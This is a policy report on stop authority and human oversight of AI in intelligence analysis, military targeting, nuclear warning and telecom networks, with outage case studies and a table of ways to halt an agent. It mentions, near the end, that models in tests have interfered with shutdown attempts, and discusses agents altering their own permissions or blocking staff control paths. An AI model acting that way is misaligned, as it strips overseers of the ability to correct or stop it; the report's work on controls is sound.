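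Confidence describes how well the evidence supports a judgment and is separate from probability. Under ICD 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But ODNI did not define the confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently, as the National Intelligence University found. A model that merges reports from two agencies therefore cannot treat "moderate confidence" as equivalent in both.

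ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements*, requires a numbered citation for every judgment that depends on a source. Federal News Network reports that another standard, from December 2024, covers citations of public and commercial information, including services that use AI.

ODNI also signed a directive specifically on AI, ICD 505, in January 2025 and later amended it. Under this directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Staff must be able to review and challenge the AI's findings, and to reject or replace them when appropriate. Agencies must keep data traceable between the AI's inputs and outputs as far as practicable. They must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

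ICD 505 requires each agency's chief AI officer to oversee its AI systems up to their removal from use, and requires agencies to have a process for responding to inaccurate outputs. These requirements come close to stop authority, but the directive does not give the analyst on shift the right to suspend a model for everyone. Neither ICD 505 nor ICD 203 contains a procedure for recalling a product.

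ICD 505 exempts some AI tools used by staff at an intelligence agency inside a larger department. It does not cover a tool that the department provides if staff do not use it for intelligence and the tool is not on an intelligence network. For example, the directive does not apply when a defence intelligence analyst uses the department's general chatbot to rewrite a leave policy, but it does apply once she pastes in an intelligence report.

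### What became of the October 2024 framework

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned several uses of AI. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, accountable staff.

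President Trump cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not name the framework, but it was NSM-25's companion document, so the cancellation almost certainly covers it.

The new memorandum requires national security AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. For an analytic tool, the outcomes include what readers did with its summaries, so the definition is broad enough to cover a recall, although the memorandum does not require one.

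Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum loosened or tightened oversight. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies now have little information on how to protect rights in practice. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. EPIC has the better argument for intelligence analysis, because the cancelled framework specified whether an analyst should put a warning on an AI summary, and a general requirement of controllability does not.

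Several replacement documents were due by 3 September 2026, including a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The White House wanted that policy to match, where appropriate, the rules for civilian agencies in OMB memorandum M-25-21. If it does, it could extend the memorandum's duties on human oversight, intervention and fail-safes to intelligence tools. Agencies should check their internal channels for these documents, since some may never be made public.

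ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices and impact assessments from the cancelled framework, so the status of those parts is now unclear. Its rules on accountability, labelling and rejection do not depend on that framework. The Director of National Intelligence cannot leave the subject without rules, because a federal statute, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* summarises, requires the director to keep AI policies up to date. Until the position is clear, an intelligence service can write the old warning requirement into its own procedures with little effort.

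### The Pentagon's strategy and its older principles

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of its projects puts leading AI models in the hands of three million staff at all classification levels. Another develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

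The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "governable", requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This principle applies to AI in general, including analysts' tools as well as weapons.

The 2026 strategy neither repeals nor mentions these principles. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the obstacles that the strategy sets out to remove. The strategy's wording is narrower, since its section on responsible AI objects to ideological tuning and to suppliers' limits on lawful military use. But the department also ordered its AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The ability to deactivate a misbehaving system is a departmental principle,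 so a programme could in theory ask the board to waive it.

The strategy also sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, so the model behind an analyst's familiar summary page may change several times a year. ICD 505 requires agencies to test for unexpected shifts in performance, and a service that accepts new models this quickly would have to repeat its tests just as often.

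### Directive 3000.09 and the software outside the weapon

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators (here, the people using the weapon) exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is the Pentagon policy that people most often cite as proof that a human stays in control, but it does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

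Under the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department must test the weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates. People must be able to intervene when a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies. The operator's controls must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Some systems also need approval from senior officials, but the Deputy Secretary may waive this requirement "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported.

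The directive applies to weapon systems. It counts a weapon that finds, ranks and suggests targets as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator selects which to attack. If the same ranking software runs on a computer at headquarters and sends its list to a pilot by message, it is not part of a weapon. The directive's testing and deactivation rules then do not apply to it, although the pilot may rely on it just as heavily.

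CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system, including software that combines sensor data and selects targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) instead favours updating the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would cover the headquarters software, but it would need a boundary, because almost any intelligence summary can eventually contribute to a strike and senior officials cannot review every tool that writes one. A workable boundary might be whether the output names a specific person, place or object to attack.

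Other rules govern analysis for targeting. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the 230-page 2016 version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on developing targets, which warned of the strategic damage that follows when staff fail to exercise due diligence. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, based on internal documents that Bloomberg had seen, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

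NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one, so anyone relying on it should check for a replacement. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision might compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a revision has had either effect.

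A statute would be harder to waive. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). A panel's approval creates no duty, so any duty would depend on the text of the final act, if Congress passes one.

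### Nuclear decisions

American commitments to human control are firmest for nuclear weapons, but they protect the execution of a decision better than the analysis behind it.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It named three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. The section is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. It does not mention the step before the decision, in which staff tell the president whether an attack is under way.

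In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar joint commitment with the United States that year. The October 2024 framework turned the promise into a ban on certain uses of AI, but President Trump cancelled the framework. A later administration can also replace the posture review, because it is only a policy.

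The main diplomatic commitment is narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and it would allow an AI to write the warning that a human decision-maker reads.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly and established within minutes that the alarm was false. An AI that merged all the sensor data into one assessment could remove that check unless staff could still see each sensor's own data. For analysis at this level, direct access to the original data is as important as a human in the loop.

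### Allies and the United Nations

British and allied rules on analysis add little to the American ones. Britain's standard for defence AI, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. NATO's principles for responsible AI include traceability and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but each member applies them under its own law.

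The practical problem for allies is sharing AI-written analysis. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysis and targeting. If an American unit shares a summary through such a system and later withdraws it, notice of the withdrawal must reach every allied headquarters that received the summary. A British officer may also need to know that AI wrote the summary before deciding how much oversight is appropriate.

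On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The working definition in the earlier talks covered systems that select and engage a target without human intervention. If the drafters keep that definition, the rules will not cover software that only recommends targets, even when the person considering a recommendation has very little time.

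### Whether a few seconds of review count as judgment

Neither the American nor the British formula defines "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper described it as a flexible term with no single correct level. No public American rule sets a minimum time for reviewing an AI recommendation or specifies what the reviewer must examine.

The Department of War treats military AI as a race and holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had earlier doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. "I don't think that's possible anymore," he told The Washington Times (2024).

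A better argument for speed in analysis is that intelligence services collect far more than their staff can examine, so without AI, they can miss important files because they never open them. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Faster analysis can also protect civilians, for instance when a last-minute report shows that a family has moved into a building on the target list.

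Critics reply that approval means little if the person cannot examine what she approves. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience of a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment, though his title also lends some support to the other side, since people kill the wrong people without AI too.

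Evidence from conflicts is limited, and much of it comes from people with an interest in defending or exposing how AI was used. The most detailed account concerns Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

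If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking whether someone is male would catch hardly any of those errors.

The American record is less specific. US officials confirmed that Maven had helped to find targets for February 2024 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and said that people had checked its suggestions. The Army unit that the Georgetown researchers studied wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Bloomberg reported that year that soldiers in the same unit correctly recognised tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. At that time, a human check added a lot of accuracy if the soldier had time to look, though newer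 models may well do better.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that concern grew in 2026 after the Pentagon used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. A deadly strike on a school in Iran drew particular attention to AI targeting. That attention alone does not show that an AI error caused the strike. Preventing another one depends on knowing the cause, because an outdated map, for example, needs a different correction from a faulty summary.

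Review time alone is a poor test of whether a person can exercise judgment. A sailor with ten seconds to confirm that a radar track is an incoming missile can exercise real judgment, because the threat is distinctive and her commander decided hours earlier where and when to use the defences. An officer with ten seconds to confirm that a man belongs to a militia, based on phone records she has not seen, can only agree or disagree with the machine. To exercise judgment, a person needs some evidence independent of the AI's conclusion, enough time to use it, and the freedom to refuse.

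An organisation can partly measure how well its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Suppose later checks show that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and reviewers rejected 10. Even if all 10 rejections were correct, reviewers missed 90 errors. A commander could see from these figures that the review isn't working, even without settling what "appropriate" means.

### The analyst's summarising model

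The language model in the intelligence example selects and condenses incoming reports, and a person handles every use of the summary. This satisfies most of the American rules on paper. But if 2,000 reports arrive each day and the model passes on 100, it filters out the other 1,900 without human review.

Source tracing is the easiest control to build. Each sentence of a summary should link to the passage it came from, and staff should check whether the passage supports the sentence, because a language model can attach a real citation to an invented claim. The link should also lead back to the original source. Three agencies may repeat a single informant's story, and counting their reports as three confirmations overstates the evidence.

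The model should copy expressions of probability and confidence word for word, name the agency that used them, and add none of its own. When a model writes "likely", the word may reflect how such sentences are usually worded rather than an estimate of probability. If the analyst wants a probability for the combined evidence, ICD 203 requires her to judge it herself and explain its basis.

A second reader is useful only if she sees something the first reader did not. Someone who reads the summary and then glances at the sources is prone to automation bias. The service could instead have her read a random sample of the rejected reports before she sees the summary. If five of the 1,900 rejected reports were important and she reads 100, she has about a 24% chance of finding at least one that day. If the model makes similar mistakes every day, her chance of finding one within a week is about 85%.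 Sampling is therefore likely to catch a persistent fault but will often miss a single urgent report, so the service also needs a list of sources and subjects that always go directly to a person.

Any analyst should be able to reject a summary, and the senior analyst on each shift should be able to suspend the model for everyone without asking the chief AI officer first. A partial suspension is often enough, for example if the model misreads one language. She then has to deal with what the model has already written:

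1. Establish when the fault began. The date of the last model update is a good first guess, so each summary should carry the version that wrote it.
2. Search for every product that used a faulty summary, including products that other people wrote.
3. Contact the recipients in order of urgency. Someone planning a strike needs a telephone call and must confirm that she has understood, whereas an email will do for the readers of a monthly review.
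4. State which sentence was wrong, what replaces it and whether the overall judgment changes. ICD 203 already requires analysts to explain changed judgments.
5. Mark the faulty text in every archive that an AI can search, so that the model does not use its own withdrawn summary as a source.

ICD 505's labels make the search in the second step easier. If security prevents a visible label, the service needs a private register of the products that AI influenced. The service should also practise a recall with a harmless invented error and count how many recipients the recall reaches in an hour.

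While the model is off, reading all 2,000 reports at three minutes each would take 100 hours, or a full shift for about 13 people. Few services keep that many in reserve, and ICD 203 requires analysis to arrive in time to be useful. The realistic fallback is to read the priority list in full, sort the rest with simple keyword searches, and tell recipients which subjects nobody covered that day. Without that last step, a commander could mistake the lack of a warning for evidence that nothing has happened.

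## Telephone and data networks

Staff at a phone company usually reach their equipment over the same network they manage. If an AI agent brings that network down, it can also cut off the people with the authority to stop it. The law in this sector has detailed rules on keeping emergency calls connected, but it barely covers how staff regain control.

### From predicting faults to changing settings

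Network companies use AI to forecast traffic, relieve congestion, detect attacks and automate maintenance, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecommunications regulator commissioned. NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* also lists saving energy and correcting "configuration drift", which means resetting equipment whose settings no longer match the approved ones.

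An AI that predicts equipment failures only sends an engineer to inspect the part. An AI that saves power switches off some of a mast's radio equipment at quiet times and has to switch it back on before people need it. An AI that steers traffic moves phones to a neighbouring mast, which may then overload. Drift correction, which restores approved settings, could undo an engineer's emergency repair because the repair also departs from those settings. Staff who stop an agent during a fault therefore have to suspend drift correction too.

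TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy on six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring | Run the network by hand |
| 1 | Carries out some routine steps | Everything else |
| 2 | Makes changes and helps to monitor | Analyse problems and decide |
| 3 | Monitors and makes changes; helps to analyse and decide | Share the decisions and oversee the system |
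| 4 | Analyses and decides by itself in selected scenarios | Help to set its goals |
| 5 | Does all of this in every scenario | Nothing routine |

Stop authority becomes most important between Levels 3 and 4. A TM Forum report hosted by Nokia explains that machines at Level 3 still rely on human oversight, while those at Level 4 make decisions autonomously. At Level 4, people are at best on the loop. The level does not indicate whether they could intervene, so a company can reach it with or without an effective off switch.

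An autonomy level also describes one network task, not the whole network, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out. A company that announces Level 4 may have reached it only for saving power at night.

TM Forum found that most operators were between Levels 2 and 3 in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In NVIDIA's survey, which looks ahead to 2026 budgets, 88% of organisations put themselves between Levels 1 and 3. Bain & Company's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20% of surveyed operators claimed Level 4 or 5 in selected areas. These figures are compatible because one company can be at Level 4 for energy and Level 2 for its central routers. They also depend heavily on self-reporting, although TM Forum has standardised its evaluation method since 2024 and more operators now have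 their Level 4 claims validated, according to its *Assessing CSPs progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks*.

### Duties to keep calls connecting

The main American, European, British and Australian rules on phone networks require companies to provide continuous service and account for outages, but none expressly requires them to be able to stop an AI. A few do require equipment or records that staff would need to stop an AI safely.

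In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires mobile companies to pass on all 911 calls, report large outages and promptly warn emergency call centres. Companies that deliver 911 calls directly to those centres must also certify their measures for backup power, separate circuits and network monitoring every year. The FCC asks whether the links that bring monitoring data to the control centre follow physically separate routes. These links help staff see a failure, but they might not carry commands back to the equipment. A mobile company is not covered by this certification rule merely because its customers dial 911.

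In the EU, the NIS2 Directive replaced the security duties in the telecoms code in October 2024. Network companies must plan for incidents, backups and disaster recovery. Where appropriate, they must also have secure emergency communications for their own staff. The telecoms code still requires phone companies to take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted, though in early 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the code. A company that could not stop a faulty AI agent would struggle to show that it was meeting these duties, but a regulator would have to base that case on the rules' general wording.

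British law defines a "security compromise" to include anything that compromises a network's availability, so an AI error that does this counts even if no attacker is involved. Regulations from 2022 require companies to keep a copy in the UK of the information they need to run the network normally, and an offline copy where that is proportionate. Staff could use such a copy to restore the old settings after an AI makes a bad change. The UK government's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* has separate sections on recovery and on the management plane, meaning the connections through which staff control equipment. The code is guidance, but the regulator, Ofcom, takes it into account. Companies that breach the underlying security duties can be fined up to 10% of turnover.

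In 2024, Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for being poorly prepared for a 2023 failure in which nearly 14,000 attempts to call the emergency services did not connect. BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and the staff did not know the procedure. Ofcom could make the same complaint about a company that had not tested the fallback for its AI.

Australia's rules are the most specific. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) requires phone companies to give callers access to the emergency number, 000 or "Triple Zero", and to carry each call to the point where the emergency call service takes over. The companies also need a management plan under ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2025) before making significant changes to their operations or network that will affect emergency calls. Giving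 an AI agent control of thousands of masts could well count as such a change.

Since 1 November 2025, companies have also had to "wilt", or switch off, a mast that cannot carry emergency calls and has lost all connection to the core network, which routes calls and data. ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages* explains that wilting forces phones to make emergency calls through another company's network, if one is within range. The duty is binding, but it applies to the mast and not to the software that controls it.

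The nearest equivalent to a stop requirement is in an Australian industry code. Companies must maintain remote access to their network management tools, with enough redundancy to use them when the network core fails (ACMA, 2025). Communications Alliance (2025), an industry body, had already published guidance on this access in February. The ACMA's announcement does not mention AI, but staff could use the same access to disconnect an agent. Companies must also thoroughly test changes that may affect emergency calls.

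The maximum penalty for breaking the Triple Zero rules has risen to A$30 million, according to the Australian Government's *Review beginning triple zero system*. In a separate Act, the Australian Government (2025) allowed the ACMA and an official called the Triple Zero Custodian to seek data on how a company managed its network before, during and after an outage, which could include an AI agent's logs. Companies should check the current rules, because the ACMA's *Proposed amendments to the Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2026) would change them again.

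### Rogers, 8 July 2022

A configuration error by staff during planned work, not AI, caused the failure at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. The error also cut staff off from the equipment they had to repair.

Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services over one shared core. At 4:43 a.m., in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade, staff who were tidying up the settings deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core. The filter had limited the routing information that those routers passed on. Without it, they sent the core far more than it could process. The core began to fail within two minutes and had stopped carrying traffic by 4:58. A limit on how many routes each core router would accept could have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one.

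The Rogers outage lasted about 26 hours and cut off service to more than 12 million customers, including businesses that process electronic payments. Many customers could not reach 911, partly because Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed on its network instead of searching for a rival's. Australia's wilting rule addresses this situation.

The network that Rogers staff used to manage their equipment also ran over the failed core. The control centre had no backup connection from another company, so technicians had to travel to the routers. Many of them could not call each other because their phones used Rogers. Nearly five hours after the failure began, the company was sending out competitors' SIM cards so staff at remote sites could talk to the people directing the repair.

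Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Staff could not read the failed routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the routers that fed them.

Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk. But its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating was "Low", which allowed staff to skip laboratory tests and senior approval. Xona Partners found that this departed from industry norms, which treat such a change as dangerous regardless of earlier successes. An AI agent that gains more freedom with each successful change could repeat the mistake much faster.

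Rogers has since built a separate management network, added backup connections from other companies and put limits on its routers. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2024) accepted that these measures addressed the cause of the outage. (The CRTC is the Canadian regulator.)

### Optus, 18 September 2025

AI did not cause the emergency call failure at the Australian company Optus either. Most of the network kept working, so hardly anyone noticed that Triple Zero calls were failing.

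Optus had asked its contractor, Nokia, to upgrade 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody had diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the independent review that Kerry Schott led for the Optus board. About 75% of emergency calls from the affected areas failed for almost 14 hours. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two deaths related to calls that did not connect.

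Several people and systems could have raised the alarm:

- Alerts sounded at both companies. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had caused a false alarm, and nobody investigated further.
- Checks after the upgrade missed a rise in failed calls. In iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, the Optus chief executive said that the company's data had looked normal and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls. The Schott review found that it did monitor them, but only as a national total, which hid the regional failure.
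- Five people told an Optus call centre that they could not get through, and the centre did not pass on their warnings, according to AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage*.
- Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, saw nothing unusual. Of the 605 phone numbers affected, 66 reached another network, as iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports. That is about five an hour.

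The review blamed the ten mistakes it listed on carelessness and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly carried out a procedure that three reviewers had approved, and that the review never explained why that procedure was chosen. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus had also given Nokia incorrect instructions. The objection matters for automation because an AI agent that followed the same approved procedure would have blocked the same calls, and more discipline would not have helped.

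Monitoring the failure rate in each region would have helped. Suppose people in one region make 40 emergency calls an hour and 2% normally fail. An alarm that sounds whenever at least three calls in a batch of five fail would give a false alarm about once every two months. If three-quarters of calls were failing, it would have a 90% chance of sounding after the first batch, in about eight minutes. Calls are rarer at night, so the company would also need regular test calls. It should count each phone only once, because one broken handset can redial many times.

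The wilting rule would not have helped these callers, because it applies only when a mast has lost all connection to the core, and Optus's masts were still connected. A company that relies on this legal trigger alone could therefore miss a failure that affects only emergency calls.

ACMA (2026) took Optus to the Federal Court in July, alleging 1,005 contraventions of its duties to give access to the emergency service and to carry emergency calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million in total, though courts rarely impose the maximum. Because the case concerns calls that did not connect, Optus would face the same allegations if an AI agent had isolated the firewall.

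### A control path that survives the failure

Rogers needed out-of-band management, a way to reach its equipment when its main network was down. Staff connect to each important router through a separate line, often from another phone company or by satellite, so they can send commands during an outage. Xona Partners recommends separating the management network physically and logically from the network that carries customers' traffic. Stop authority in this sector depends on this separate access because, unlike a water engineer who can walk to a pump, network staff cannot reach several thousand masts in time.

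A separate path for reaching network equipment during an outage needs its own cable, login system and directory of equipment addresses, as well as enough backup power. Staff need phones that work on another company's network and a printed list of whom to call. When a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres in October 2021, its engineers lost both their normal and backup access and had to travel to the sites. A company can find hidden dependencies on the main network by disconnecting it in a test and seeing which tools still work.

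The AI agent should not have access to the separate management path that staff use. If the agent and the staff share one management network, staff may have to cut their own connection to cut the agent's, and a faulty agent could block the path by mistake. The separate path also attracts attackers, since anyone who controls it controls the network, so the company should limit access to a few named people and record everything they do there.

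Operators need to be able to detect a failure as well as reach their equipment. Optus could reach its equipment throughout the failure but, unaware of the problem, had no reason to do so. The control path has to carry independent measurements as well as commands, including the results of test calls that pass through the same equipment as real emergency calls.

Test calls can succeed even while a network is failing. During a large Telstra outage in July 2026, the company's test calls to Triple Zero succeeded while the fault was still spreading, according to *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*. Staff had noticed a small rise in failed calls early on and later isolated the faulty device. About 3,200 emergency calls moved to other networks, far more than in the Optus case, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million user outage*. Telstra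 customers' phones were having trouble registering on its network, so they looked for another one. A phone that still seems to have a working connection may not look for another network.

### The mobile network agent

The agent in the mobile network example changes signal strength, antenna angle and the rules for passing calls between masts. The company should first block it from changing any setting that controls emergency calls, the management connections or the agent's own permissions. Even small settings can matter. Optus had cut a timer for emergency call attempts from 600 seconds to 10 to help one model of phone, and the Schott review identified that timer as the only significant difference between Optus's network and its competitors' networks.

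The agent should then make its changes in stages. To adjust 5,000 masts, it could start with 20 that are far apart, so that each has unchanged neighbours whose signal covers much of the same area. A separate system checks ordinary and emergency calls around those masts before letting the agent continue. The wait between stages depends on how quickly a fault would show up in those checks.

Early successes are a poor reason to shorten the wait. Rogers had completed five phases before its failure, and Optus had upgraded 15 firewalls. Even if every change were equally risky, 15 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The changes also differed. Optus engineers isolated the equipment in the failed upgrade, but had not done so in the six previous upgrades of the same type of firewall.

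Each mast should store its last working settings and return to them automatically unless it receives confirmation of new settings within a fixed time, such as ten minutes. This works even when the new settings have cut the mast off, because the mast does not need to receive an order. The confirmation should come from the system that checks the calls, because an agent that confirms its own changes may approve a fault it cannot see.

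Xona Partners could not establish whether automatic rollback would have helped with the routers where the Rogers error began. Rollback on a timer only protects against a change that breaks something before the time runs out. If a fault appears the next morning, when traffic rises, staff need to be able to reverse everything the agent has done since a chosen time. The agent should therefore group its changes into numbered batches and make none during other planned work on the same part of the network. Otherwise, staff may be unable to tell which change to undo, as happened at Rogers.

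Reversing a faulty change may not restore service immediately. In February 2024, AT&T reversed a faulty change to its American mobile network in about two hours, but full service took at least 12 hours to return because so many phones tried to reconnect at the same time. Rogers had learned from an outage in 2021 and avoided this problem in 2022 by letting phones reconnect gradually. A network company should prepare the same controls before it gives an agent access to many masts, and keep them in a system that works without the agent.

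When an alarm sounds, the person on shift should freeze the agent and any drift correction before looking for the cause. Freezing causes little disruption, because the masts keep working on their current settings. If a contractor runs the network, as Nokia did for Optus, staff at each company need the right to freeze the agent without the other company's agreement.

In this example, a person normally has to approve taking a mast out of service. Wilting, in which a mast shuts down because it has lost its connection to the core network, has to be an exception. A simple rule in the mast itself should trigger the shutdown, and the agent must not be able to switch the mast back on to improve coverage. If a mast is still connected and only its emergency calls are failing, a person has to decide whether to shut it down. In a city, a shutdown will probably move callers to another network. In a remote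 area with no other network, it would also end the ordinary calls that people could still use to get help, so staff should keep the mast on, restore its previous settings and tell the emergency services which area is affected.

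## Designing and testing the stop and the fallback

Operators in all four sectors have much the same options when an AI system misbehaves. The most drastic option is not always the safest, because cutting the power can destroy the records staff need to find the fault. Slowing an agent down may give them enough time to see what it is doing.

### From slowing down to cutting the power

| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | What it can break |
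|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | The rapid build-up of damage | Every kind of action, at a lower rate | Tasks with deadlines |
| Remove one capability | One kind of action, such as paying new recipients | Everything else, including attempts to reach the same result another way | Half-finished tasks that need the capability |
| Require approval | Any action without a person's consent | The AI's analysis and proposals | Fast adjustments; the staff's ability to keep up |
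| Revoke its credentials | New actions through those accounts | The model; orders that other systems have already accepted | Other programs that share the accounts |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that arrived with the latest version | Older faults; the effects of past actions | Links to tools and data that have changed since |
| Disconnect it | All commands to the equipment or service | The model; the equipment, on its last settings | Equipment that needs constant commands |
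| Halt the computation | New output | Instructions already sent; copies on other servers | Half-finished tasks |
| Cut the power | Everything on that machine | Effects elsewhere; copies on other servers | Logs; equipment that is unsafe without power |

Several research proposals start with mild measures because these keep more of the service running. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then pauses and isolates it, and finally uses an irreversible kill switch. *MI9* (2025), a similar framework, reserves emergency termination for critical violations that milder measures have failed to contain, because an abrupt shutdown can corrupt an agent's working state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour.

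Trying the mildest measure first makes sense for slow errors, but with a fast system it can use up all the available time. If staff try three mild measures, and each takes 20 seconds to apply and a minute to judge, they lose four minutes before they reach one that works. An operator should decide in advance which measure suits each kind of fault, so that staff can go straight to it.

Where an operator should put its main stop depends partly on what it controls. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's links to tools and services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. A halt at one place may leave the others working. Of these, an operator that rents its model usually controls only the links to tools and sometimes the program's server, so its main stop belongs there.

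Stopping an agent at its links to tools also lets staff block its actions whatever the model writes, because the model only produces output and conventional software turns that output into actions. In tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop should not rely on the model's cooperation.

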